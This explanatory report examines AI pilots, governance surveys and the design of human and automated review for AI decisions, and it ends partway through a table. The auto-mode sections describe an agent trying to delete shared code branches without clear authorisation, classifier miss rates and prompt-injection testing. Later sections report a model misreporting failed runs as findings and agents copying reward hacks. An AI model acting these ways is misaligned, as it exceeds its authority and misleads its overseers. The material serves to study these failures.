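Muney told ProPublica that he had helped build a system comparable to Cigna's at UnitedHealthcare, another large insurer, and other executives said that such systems existed in various forms across the industry. UnitedHealthcare did not directly say whether it used one. These accounts suggest that Cigna was not alone in automating refusals, but they do not show how long doctors elsewhere spent on each claim. A regulator could ask every insurer for the same figures: how many claims software flagged for refusal, how long a doctor spent on each, how many of those refusals the doctor overturned, and how many planted errors the doctor caught.

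## Why do other AI pilots never reach production?

Cigna and Amazon already had their systems in use when people began to ask who was checking them. In many other organisations, a pilot works but then waits months for permission to go into production, or never gets it. Consultants often blame weak governance, meaning poor rules, roles and committees for controlling AI. There is reasonable evidence that approval processes delay projects, but much less that they are the main reason projects end.

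### How system approval becomes a queue

Suppose the pilot at the claims desk impresses the insurer's other departments, and they start pilots of their own. One committee must approve every system before it goes into production. The committee meets monthly and has time for four proposals at each meeting. Departments submit three new ones a month, so the committee seems to have time to spare.

But the committee has no written criteria, so departments have to guess what evidence it wants. If it sends back a share *r* of proposals at each meeting, the average proposal needs 1 / (1 − *r*) hearings. When it sends back a third, that average is 1.5, and three new proposals a month need 4.5 hearings. The committee can hold only four a month, so its backlog grows by about four proposals a year. It could have kept up if it had told departments in advance what to bring.

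Each approval also adds to the committee's future work, because a system that changes enough needs fresh approval. If each system needs this twice a year, 24 systems would fill all 48 of the committee's yearly slots and leave none for new proposals.

Legal and security reviews can add further delay if they start late. If each takes six weeks, doing them one after the other once the pilot ends adds twelve weeks to the schedule, while doing both during a twelve-week pilot adds none. Late reviews can also make the pilot's results obsolete. If the security team finds that the system can read customers' medical files and removes that access, the insurer has to test the system again, because it may decide claims differently without them. BDO's *Why AI Stalls After the Pilot* lists late involvement of risk, compliance and security teams among six common barriers, along with unclear authority to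 make decisions. BDO, an accounting and advisory firm, gives no data on how common each barrier is and offers its help alongside the list.

Even a thorough review leaves some risk. If the claims system gets 1% of its decisions wrong, it makes 60 mistakes a day, and somebody has to decide whether the insurer can accept the ones that reviewers miss. A lawyer or a security officer can describe the risk without having the authority to accept it. Committee members also have a reason to ask for one more study, because colleagues may blame them if a system they approved fails, while the claims department bears the consequences of delay.

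EY (2026) surveyed 500 US business leaders at technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Seventy percent said their company managed AI approvals centrally. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders could halt an important project on their own authority if it failed safety and ethical standards, while 42% said this needed the board or chief executive. A firm can give several people the power to stop a project and still have nobody who can accept the remaining risk and let it go ahead.

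Tom Puthiyamadam of Grant Thornton, another accounting and advisory firm, believes that central review bodies "become overwhelmed" and slow projects down without reducing risk. Zapier's *The Ultimate Enterprise AI Governance Report*, based on a survey of 200 technical staff and leaders at large companies, also concludes that central approval boards can't keep pace. Both accounts are plausible, but they are much weaker evidence than the waiting-time logs researchers have for code review.

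### Waiting for approval or going round it

A department that cannot get quick approval can wait, launch a reduced version, or go ahead without permission. *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey of IT and security leaders published by Protegrity, which sells data security software. Security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects before production at 82.9% of organisations, and 81.6% had deployed AI in a reduced form.

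A survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, and Sapio Research found an even higher figure. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of the 1,200 senior decision-makers surveyed in June and July 2026 said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the previous year. The figure is less striking because a single affected project is enough for a yes. If a company has 50 AI projects, each with an independent 5% chance of such a delay, there is a 92% chance that at least one will be delayed. A delayed project may also still reach production.

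In OneTrust's survey, a third of respondents also said staff had turned to unapproved AI when the official tools or processes took too long to arrive. At the insurer, a manager might avoid the committee by continuing to call the claims system a pilot while it handles more and more cases. This is harder for federal agencies because the US government's exemption for pilots covers only those of limited scale and duration.

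The most quoted figure on bypassing governance comes from a survey EY (2026) published in September. It covered 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, and 47% said their organisation had bypassed its governance process to meet a deployment deadline. A single bypass at any time counted as a yes, so the figure doesn't measure the share of deployments that skip review. With 202 respondents, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points even if EY had chosen them at random. Some respondents may also have been unaware of a bypass or unwilling to admit one.

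Almost all of these companies (98%) had a formal AI governance policy, so many of those that bypassed governance did so despite having a policy. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) also reports that 92% of organisations that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed some deployment decisions. Some of those problems may have been minor, but a department that skips such a review risks launching with faults it could have found.

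Nobody knows exactly how much AI is used without approval. In EY's earlier survey of technology companies, executives reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives had no formal approval or oversight, but they would have trouble counting projects they hadn't been told about. One AI leader interviewed for Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) discovered that their company had no clear inventory of its active AI tools and models. Nobody there was systematically tracking what teams built, so the teams may not have been evading a process.

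*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents, found that workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. These figures suggest a great deal of "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without their employer's approval. But some employers may allow personal accounts, and drafting emails with a chatbot does not put a stalled pilot into production. Official statistics can also miss shadow AI. For *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone, asking for the person responsible for technology, and it warns that this method gives no insight into such use.

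### What the surveys of stalled pilots measured

In August and September 2025, Deloitte asked 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries to estimate what percentage of their AI experiments, such as pilots and test cases, had moved into production. A quarter answered 40% or more.

This does not mean that three quarters of pilots fail. A company that had moved 39% of its experiments into production would fall below the line, and so would one whose pilots were all going well but had started recently. If a firm started a pilot at the beginning of each month for a year, and every pilot reached production after exactly nine months, only four of the twelve, or 33%, would be in production at the end of the year. Nine months is realistic. MIT NANDA reported that companies with more than $100 million in revenue took at least that long, while the fastest mid-sized firms took 90 days.

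54% of Deloitte's respondents expected to have 40% of their pilots in production within three to six months. But 40% is not a natural target. A pilot tests whether an idea works, so a company that puts every pilot into production is probably testing only safe ideas or ignoring bad results.

In early 2026, Grant Thornton surveyed nearly 1,000 senior business leaders in the United States. Its most quoted finding is that 78% lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. A leader who thought the organisation would very probably pass could still lack full confidence. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) describes the same group as lacking "strong" confidence, which would be more worrying. Either way, the question was about a hypothetical audit of the whole organisation, so the answers don't show how many pilots stalled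 or why.

More directly on the cause, 46% of leaders in the survey said AI underperformed because controls and compliance were not working. But this is an opinion about performance, and a system can underperform before or after it reaches production. The survey also found that 58% of companies with fully integrated AI reported that it had increased their revenue, compared with 15% of companies still piloting it. Puthiyamadam credits the companies that are ahead with having governance in place. But a company that uses AI throughout its business has far more opportunity to earn money from it than one that is still testing, whatever its governance. Grant Thornton itself warns against treating its correlations as evidence of causation.

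### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known statistic about failed pilots also comes from MIT NANDA. In August 2025, Estrada (2025) reported in Fortune magazine that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing (*MIT report*). Later that week, Kahn (2025) reported that the study had driven many technology shares sharply lower (*An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*).

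MIT NANDA asked about AI tools made for a specific business task, as opposed to general chatbots. Sixty percent of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into production. The 95% figure counts all the other organisations, including the 80% that, as Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours pointed out, had never run a pilot. Of those that had, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate on MIT NANDA's numbers was 75%.

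MIT NANDA did calculate success as a share of pilots for general chatbots, and got about 83%, which should be compared with 25%, not 5%. It also used the 95% figure for three things: organisations that get no return from generative AI, pilots without a measurable effect on profit, and custom tools that never reach production. These are different failures, since a tool can reach production and still lose money.

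The data behind the figure are thin. MIT NANDA conducted 52 interviews, collected 153 survey responses and reviewed 300 publicly announced projects. The survey respondents were recruited at four conferences, as the business author Tim Sanders notes. Wiblin suspects that the 5% comes from the interviews, in which case it represents two or three organisations. If three of 52 succeeded, the true share could lie between about 1% and 16%, even if the sample were random. Only about ten of the 52 would have run a pilot, so the 25% success rate is at least as uncertain. MIT NANDA called its figures "directionally accurate". The Wharton professor Kevin Werbach wanted it to release the full data or retract the report, according to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025).

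The study's definition of success was strict but vague. Users or executives had to have said that the tool caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. Another definition from the study, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, required deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators and a return on investment measured at six months. Under either definition, a tool that improved customers' experience but only broke even could count as a failure, as could a promising pilot still running.

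None of this measures governance. By MIT NANDA's standard, a system like Cigna's PxDx could count as a success because it saved money, however little attention doctors paid to the refusals. When MIT NANDA asked people at the 52 organisations to rate how often they met various barriers, reluctance to adopt new tools came first, followed by concerns about the quality of the AI's output. The report concludes that the real obstacle is that most AI tools do not learn from feedback or fit into people's work, and it dismisses as a popular myth the idea that legal issues, data and risk are to blame. It recommends agents with memory as the solution, and Wiblin points out that all four authors were working on AI agents.

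The 95% figure doesn't prove that poor governance makes pilots fail, because the report it comes from reached a different conclusion. The report comes closest to supporting that claim when it advises companies to let individual departments run AI projects while keeping clear accountability for results.

### Governance and its rivals

Surveys differ on the biggest barrier, partly because their questions differ. Grant Thornton's *Technology industry* (2026), which covers the technology firms in its survey, found that regulatory or compliance uncertainty was the top barrier to scaling AI. Deloitte's respondents put workers' skills first.

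| Source | Main barrier named | What the publisher sells or develops |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Workers' lack of skills | Consulting, including on AI |
| Grant Thornton, technology firms | Regulatory or compliance uncertainty | Audit and advisory services |
| Zapier | Governance | Automation software |
| MIT NANDA | Tools that do not learn or fit the work | Infrastructure for AI agents |

Each publisher offers something to address the barrier it found. The findings could still be true, since a firm may sell governance advice because its clients need it. But a survey's designers choose which barriers to list and which results to put in the headline, so findings that don't help the publisher's business deserve more weight.

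Grant Thornton's own results give some reason to doubt that governance is the main cause. Among technology firms, 48% said governance or compliance barriers had contributed to AI underperformance, about the same as the 46% across all industries who blamed controls and compliance. Yet 81% of technology firms were using agents across several business units or had fully integrated them, compared with 38% of all firms. If governance problems were the main obstacle to expanding AI use, technology firms should have reported fewer of them. But the two governance questions may have been worded differently, and firms that use more AI have more chances to run into governance problems.

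Poor data and old systems are strong competing explanations for why pilots stall. In Grant Thornton's survey, 55% of chief information officers and chief technology officers said most of their core applications were not ready for AI. Deloitte describes pilots that run for a few months on cleaned-up data, separate from the company's other systems. A project planned for three months can take 18 months once staff have to connect it to them. The insurer might find that its claims database stores plumbers' reports as scanned handwriting, or that its payment software cannot accept decisions from another program.

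A pilot can also end because it costs too much or because people don't really use the tool. A lawyer told MIT NANDA that her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but she preferred to draft with ChatGPT. A healthcare AI leader interviewed by Deloitte had often seen people start pilots without being able to say how they would expand them if they succeeded. Pilots are cheap enough that a company can keep starting new ones and put off paying for production.

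These explanations overlap with governance. If the claims system needs 84 reviewers to be safe, their salaries may exceed what it saves, and the insurer could blame either cost or oversight for the cancellation. A security review may also stop a project because its data are badly protected. The project team would then report in a survey that governance had delayed them, although the review had only revealed an existing problem.

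An organisation could separate these causes better than a survey can by recording when each pilot's team applied for approval, how long they waited, what the reviewers asked for, and why the pilot ended. The committee would be the bottleneck if most stalled pilots were complete and awaiting review, but a faster committee would make little difference if most of their teams still had to repair data or find a budget.

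### Two UK departments that stopped pilots

In January 2025 the Guardian reported that the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the UK's welfare system, had dropped at least six AI prototypes. The article, *Welfare system AI pilots dropped over 'false starts'* (Booth, 2025), was based on freedom of information requests. One prototype, A-cubed, was meant to help job centre staff guide people into work. The Independent reported that another, Aigent, summarised evidence for the letters that tell people whether they will receive a disability benefit.

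The department had presented both tools as successful proofs of concept in its annual report, as Tech Monitor notes. This is consistent with the decision to drop them, because a proof of concept shows only that something can work. Officials had admitted internally that it was a challenge to make AI systems "scalable, reliable and thoroughly tested". Reliability is mainly a technical problem, but without thorough testing, an approver would lack the evidence to approve a system. Weak assurance may therefore have contributed, but the published reasons cover the department's AI work in general, and an overloaded committee is not among them.

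DSIT closed several of its own pilots in 2026 for different reasons. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) describes a letter to a parliamentary committee from Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data. The closed tools included Redbox, which helped civil servants summarise policy and prepare briefings; Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates; and Caddy, a chatbot for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice. Murray wrote that the pilots had succeeded but that newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them. He wanted the department's experts to work on other problems and called replacing outdated government systems its most urgent task.

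Murray's explanation is believable for a tool like Redbox, although a minister has an obvious reason to describe cancelled projects as successes. General chatbots can also summarise documents, and the department kept developing two tools it considered more useful to the public, including Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital data. If Murray is right, faster approval would not have saved Redbox and might have left the department with one more system to maintain.

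## Which AI decisions should a person check, and what can replace checking them all?

The hypothetical insurer does not have to check every case, and it may cancel its claims system if safety means paying 84 reviewers to do so. Some mistakes do far more harm than others, and some kinds of claim go wrong more often, so a few well-chosen checks can prevent more harm than thousands of routine ones. The insurer can check a sample of the remaining cases to see how often the system gets them wrong, and software can do some of the checking.

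### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *L* is the loss if a wrong decision takes effect, *d* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose a five-minute review costs $4, a wrong decision costs $500, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. A review is worth doing when the chance of an error is above about 1.3%.

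The insurer's improved system gets only 1% of decisions wrong, so the average check prevents $3 of loss but costs $4. Checking all 6,000 decisions a day would cost $24,000 and prevent $18,000 of losses. The insurer would do better to check only the cases where an error is more likely or more expensive than usual.

The threshold also depends on what share of errors the reviewers catch. If they caught only 13.6%, like the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, a check would be worth $4 only when the chance of an error was above 5.9%. When a firm finds that its reviewers are missing errors, each review is worth less than the firm thought, so ordering more reviews may be the wrong response.

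The formula leaves out false alarms. If reviewers also overturn 1% of correct decisions, and each of those mistakes costs $500, the threshold rises from 1.3% to about 3%.

### Sorting decisions into risk tiers

Nobody can work out *p* and *L* for each of 6,000 claims a day. The insurer can instead use risk tiers, classes of decisions that get the same level of checking because their likely harm is similar. It might sort claims by type, amount and how unusual they are. In this invented example, the three tiers together contain 60 errors a day, with an average loss of $500.

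| Tier | Cases a day | Errors | Loss per error | Value of a first check | Value of a second check | Reviewers per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 25 | $100 | $0.30 | $0.12 | None, apart from a sample |
| Middle | 900 | 27 | $500 | $9.00 | $3.60 | One |
| High | 100 | 8 | $1,750 | $84.00 | $33.60 | Two |

The table's value for a second check is based on the assumption that reviewers miss errors independently, so the second catches 60% of the errors the first missed. When two people check the same AI decision, the second will probably catch a smaller share. But in the high tier, a second check would be worth its $4 even if it caught only an eighth as many errors as assumed.

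This plan needs 16 reviewers to do 1,100 checks a day. It prevents about $19,900 of losses a day, slightly more than checking every case once, for less than a fifth of the cost. If the insurer kept only its original two reviewers, they could check every high-tier case once and 44 of them twice. That would prevent about $9,900 of losses a day, compared with about $430 if they spent the same time on cases chosen at random.

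Tiers reduce the review work only once, and growth can cancel the reduction. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) models review work that grows at a steady percentage each year while the number of reviewers stays the same. At 30% growth, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays overload by 2.6 years. By the same formula, cutting the checks from 6,000 to 1,100 would delay it by about six and a half years.

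Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters the queue. He is mainly concerned with patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anybody can use AI to submit more. Japan's patent office, for example, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. An insurer can't ration its customers' claims, but a software company can limit how many changes its own agents submit for review.

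### Harms that money does not capture

The tiered plan leaves about 37 errors a day uncaught, whereas checking every case once would leave 24. The plan prevents more financial loss because it focuses on expensive mistakes, but more customers get a wrong decision. A $100 mistake can matter a lot to a customer who has no savings.

Whoever sets the tiers also has to decide whose losses count. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal refusals made through its PxDx system. If the insurer counted a loss only when a customer appealed and won, it would put the average loss from wrongly refusing a $500 claim at no more than $25. A check would then seem worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 27%. An insurer that counts what the customer loses will review far more of its refusals.

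Some harms don't belong in the formula. A false accusation of fraud can damage a person's reputation, and a series of small errors may fall mostly on one group of customers. The law may also require a qualified person to make certain decisions, whatever the cost. The insurer can put such cases in the top tier regardless of the amount at stake, and use the formula for the rest.

### When the estimated risk is wrong

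A tier is reliable only if the estimates behind it are accurate. Suppose the vendor's update makes the system classify burst pipes as slow leaks. The system's confidence may not change, and the claims may look routine, so they will stay in the low tier while their error rate rises. Reviewers who check only cases already considered risky will miss this mistake.

Past error rates can mislead for the same reason. If the insurer learns about errors only from the cases it reviews, nearly all of its evidence will come from the middle and high tiers, and the low tier will seem safe because nobody is checking it. So the insurer has to check some low-tier cases to find out whether the tier is still low-risk, even though each check, taken alone, costs more than it saves.

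### What a random sample can show

If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance that 300 such cases are all correct is about 5%. A reviewer who checks 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. When *n* cases contain no errors, this upper limit is about 3 / *n*.

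This assumes the reviewer catches every error in the sample. A reviewer who catches half of them would measure a 2% error rate as 1%, so finding no errors in 300 cases shows only that the rate is below about 2%.

Three hundred five-minute reviews take 25 hours, or about two days for the original two reviewers. With so few cases, the insurer could check each one more carefully than usual by asking a reviewer to decide the claim from the full file before seeing the system's decision. This would reduce automation bias and give the reviewer some practice at judging claims. The insurer should draw a separate sample from each tier, because 300 cases from the whole desk would include only about five from the high tier. It also needs new samples after a significant update to the system, because the old ones came from the previous version.

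If reviewers find three errors in a sample of 300 decisions, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, even if they missed no errors. That estimate is precise enough to detect that a supposedly safe tier has become dangerous, but not to detect a small change from one month to the next.

Sampling works badly for rare, severe harms. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 sends a $100,000 payment to the wrong account. A sample of 300 cases has a 97% chance of containing no such payment. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 cases and find no such error, which would take the original two reviewers more than 200 working days. Meanwhile, at 6,000 decisions a day, the system would make this mistake about three times a week.

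Checking every decision would not be enough either. By the formula, each check would be worth $6 and cost $4, so the insurer should make them all. But if reviewers caught 60% of these payments, a $100,000 mistake would still get through about every four working days. They might catch fewer, because people tend to miss rare problems.

Limited permissions and reversible actions are better protection here because they don't require anyone to guess which decision will be disastrous. The insurer could prevent the system from paying more than $5,000 without a person's approval, and hold every payment for a day before the money leaves.

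### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The formula and the sample both depend on the detection rate, which the insurer can estimate with planted errors, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The estimated detection rate is 60%, although with so few errors the true rate could be from about 45% to 74%. If these reviewers then find three wrong decisions in a sample of 300, the sample probably contained about five. If 16 reviewers share the 50 planted errors, each person gets only about three, which is far too few to rank the reviewers fairly.

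The result also depends on which errors the insurer plants. A claim with an extra zero in the amount is easy to spot, so a high score on such cases is weak evidence that reviewers would catch subtler mistakes, such as the wrong exclusion in a policy. Real mistakes found on appeal, with names and dates changed, make better tests. The insurer must make sure a planted refusal never reaches a customer. It should also tell reviewers that it plants errors, without saying which ones, so that the test doesn't feel like a trap.

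Planting errors can make reviewers more alert, as well as measure how well they catch mistakes. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, bursts of frequent targets similarly made people more alert, but also produced more false alarms. The insurer should therefore also measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions.

### A trial of risk tiers in breast screening

A Swedish trial tested a system of risk tiers in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations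 that scored 8 or more, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. A radiologist always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more tests.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. The improvement held for invasive cancers, so it did not come only from finding early growths that might never have caused harm. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

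Radiologists also had much less to read. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reports interim results from the first 80,000 women, with 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the standard group, or 44.3% fewer with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same reduction, 44.2%, for the full trial.

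The interim results also show how well the software sorted the examinations.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Frequency | Radiologists per examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 | Two |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 | One |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 | One |

The top tier had 7% of the examinations and 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Sorting may also have made cancers in that tier easier to notice, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Lång and colleagues therefore showed radiologists the risk scores, expecting them to miss fewer cancers in high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. The danger is that a cancer with a low score will be among thousands of healthy scans and be read only by one radiologist, who has been told that cancer is unlikely.

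The trial supports using fewer human checks, but it did not test having none. Radiologists read more than 30,000 low-risk examinations to find six cancers. Lång and colleagues assume a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. If that hour costs $200, each reading costs $4 and each cancer found costs about $20,000. Many people would consider that money well spent, but a health service with too few radiologists might prefer to use their time elsewhere.

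An insurer may not get similar results. The trial tested the scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much the tiers contributed alone. One hospital unit did all the reading, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI. Swedish researchers could also follow the women for two years and learn which cancers the screening had missed. An insurer has no comparable way to find the customers it wrongly refused, which makes random samples of its low tier more important.

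### How auto mode reviews an agent's actions

In the Swedish trial, software decided how many people would look at each case. Claude Code's auto mode goes further, because software replaces the person who would have approved most actions. It also uses tiers. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers can review and reverse those edits later. A classifier checks most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

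The classifier has more than twenty default rules about what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security (such as by turning off logs), running untrusted code, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. The classifier also has to assess whether the user authorised the action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

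The check has two stages. The first quickly decides whether to flag an action and leans towards blocking. If it flags one, a slower second stage reasons about the case before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% in a separate set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

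Anthropic found that the classifier usually identified the danger in the actions it missed, but wrongly treated them as actions the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Users reviewing the action themselves have an advantage here because they remember what they meant, but only if they read the approval prompt.

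When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the session returns to manual approval. If nobody is available to answer, the session ends instead. These limits save people from reviewing every false alarm while still alerting them to an agent that keeps trying things it shouldn't.

### Whether auto mode prevents harm in real use

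The classifier also did better in Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of sessions under auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 was roughly equivalent to deleting rows from a live database.

Anthropic took these sessions only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. More importantly, the figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the company's safety systems flag. Suppose that 6 in every 10,000 sessions caused serious harm in each mode, but the safety systems flagged 95 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as reported, although the modes were equally safe. Differences in flagging could also make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it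 is. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of all sessions in each mode that caused serious harm.

Firms can test an automated reviewer with planted errors too. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the attacks its classifier had missed. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than an ordinary agent's mistakes, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

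Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 3 / *n* approximation puts the success rate below about 0.4%. If repeated attempts at the same scenario nearly always end the same way, the effective sample is closer to 72, and the limit rises to about 4%. A determined attacker would also look for a scenario that works instead of choosing one at random.

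Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This fits the formula, since even a small chance of error justifies a check when the loss would be large and the person has time to do it properly.

Automated checks for other kinds of AI system have been tested less. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools that, for example, detect when incoming data no longer resembles the data a model was built on, or block an update that fails a safety test. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer evaluated them in realistic production settings. At the claims desk, such tools might flag a sudden rise in refusals for slow leaks on the day of the vendor's update, long before a random sample revealed enough errors to raise suspicion.

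### Do AI reviewers miss the same errors as the AI they review?

If the claims system and its automated reviewer use the same model, both may misread the policy's exclusion for slow leaks in the same way. Suppose the system makes 60 errors a day and the reviewer catches 80% of errors in general testing. At that rate it would catch 48 of the 60, but it may catch far fewer if it tends to make the same mistakes as the system.

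There is evidence of a related bias, in which a model favours its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

A model that prefers its own work might still see the mistakes in it. It might like the style of a refusal letter it wrote, for example, and still notice that the letter cites the wrong policy. But models do sometimes miss their own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment so badly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

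Results from code review are also discouraging. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examines 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects. Projects reached decisions faster when AI agents took part in certain ways, such as by starting the review, but review quality did not improve. Faster review of equal quality still saves people's time, but a firm that expects more AI reviewers to mean fewer errors should test that.

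People also share blind spots with AI reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. Some commands may look harmless to people and AI alike, so a firm can't assume that adding a person will catch what the classifier misses.

Naito objects to AI review on more general grounds, arguing that an AI reviewer can be wrong, so somebody must verify it. Naito is right that a person who relies on an unverified reviewer is approving work that nobody has really checked, and a reviewer's name in the log should not imply that they read the case. But human reviewers can be wrong too, and a firm can find out how good a reviewer is without repeating every check. A few hundred planted errors and random samples can measure an AI reviewer's detection rate much as they measure a person's. The samples matter more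 here, because the insurer can only plant the kinds of error it has already thought of.

To limit shared errors in auto mode, Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but hides the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a dangerous action. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overeager behaviour when it also saw the explanations and the results of the agent's actions. An insurer could similarly give its automated reviewer the customer's file and the system's decision, but not the system's reasons.

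### When rejected work teaches other agents to cheat

Catching a bad action may not be enough if other agents can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed this test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

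Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer did not share the agents' blind spot and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats then cheated too, even though the record marked nearly all the cheats as rejected. The rejected code still showed other agents a way to pass the test.

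The models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in a separate study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a firm shouldn't assume that a model will resist copying in every setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. He planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results show that cheating can spread but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

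Some of the experiments suggest remedies. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to normal. Warnings from honest agents also helped. One cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning about the faulty test and to 2 after a second. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

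An insurer whose agents learn from past claims could apply this by keeping rejected decisions out of the examples those agents see. It would also need to remove decisions that it first accepted and later found to be wrong. Vaid found that copying fell only from 96% to 68% with an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

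## Which roles, records and approval stages hold up as volume grows?

Samples and risk tiers protect customers only if somebody acts on the results. Suppose a sample shows that the insurer's system has begun refusing valid burst-pipe claims. In the pilot, whoever noticed could have asked the engineer in person to switch it off. In production, with an outside vendor and 750 decisions an hour, the insurer needs to decide in advance who reads the samples, who can stop the system, and how to find the customers it has already refused.

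### The minimum structure

At production volume, a firm needs at least eight things that a pilot team can do without.

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Nobody knows that a faulty model also runs in another department |
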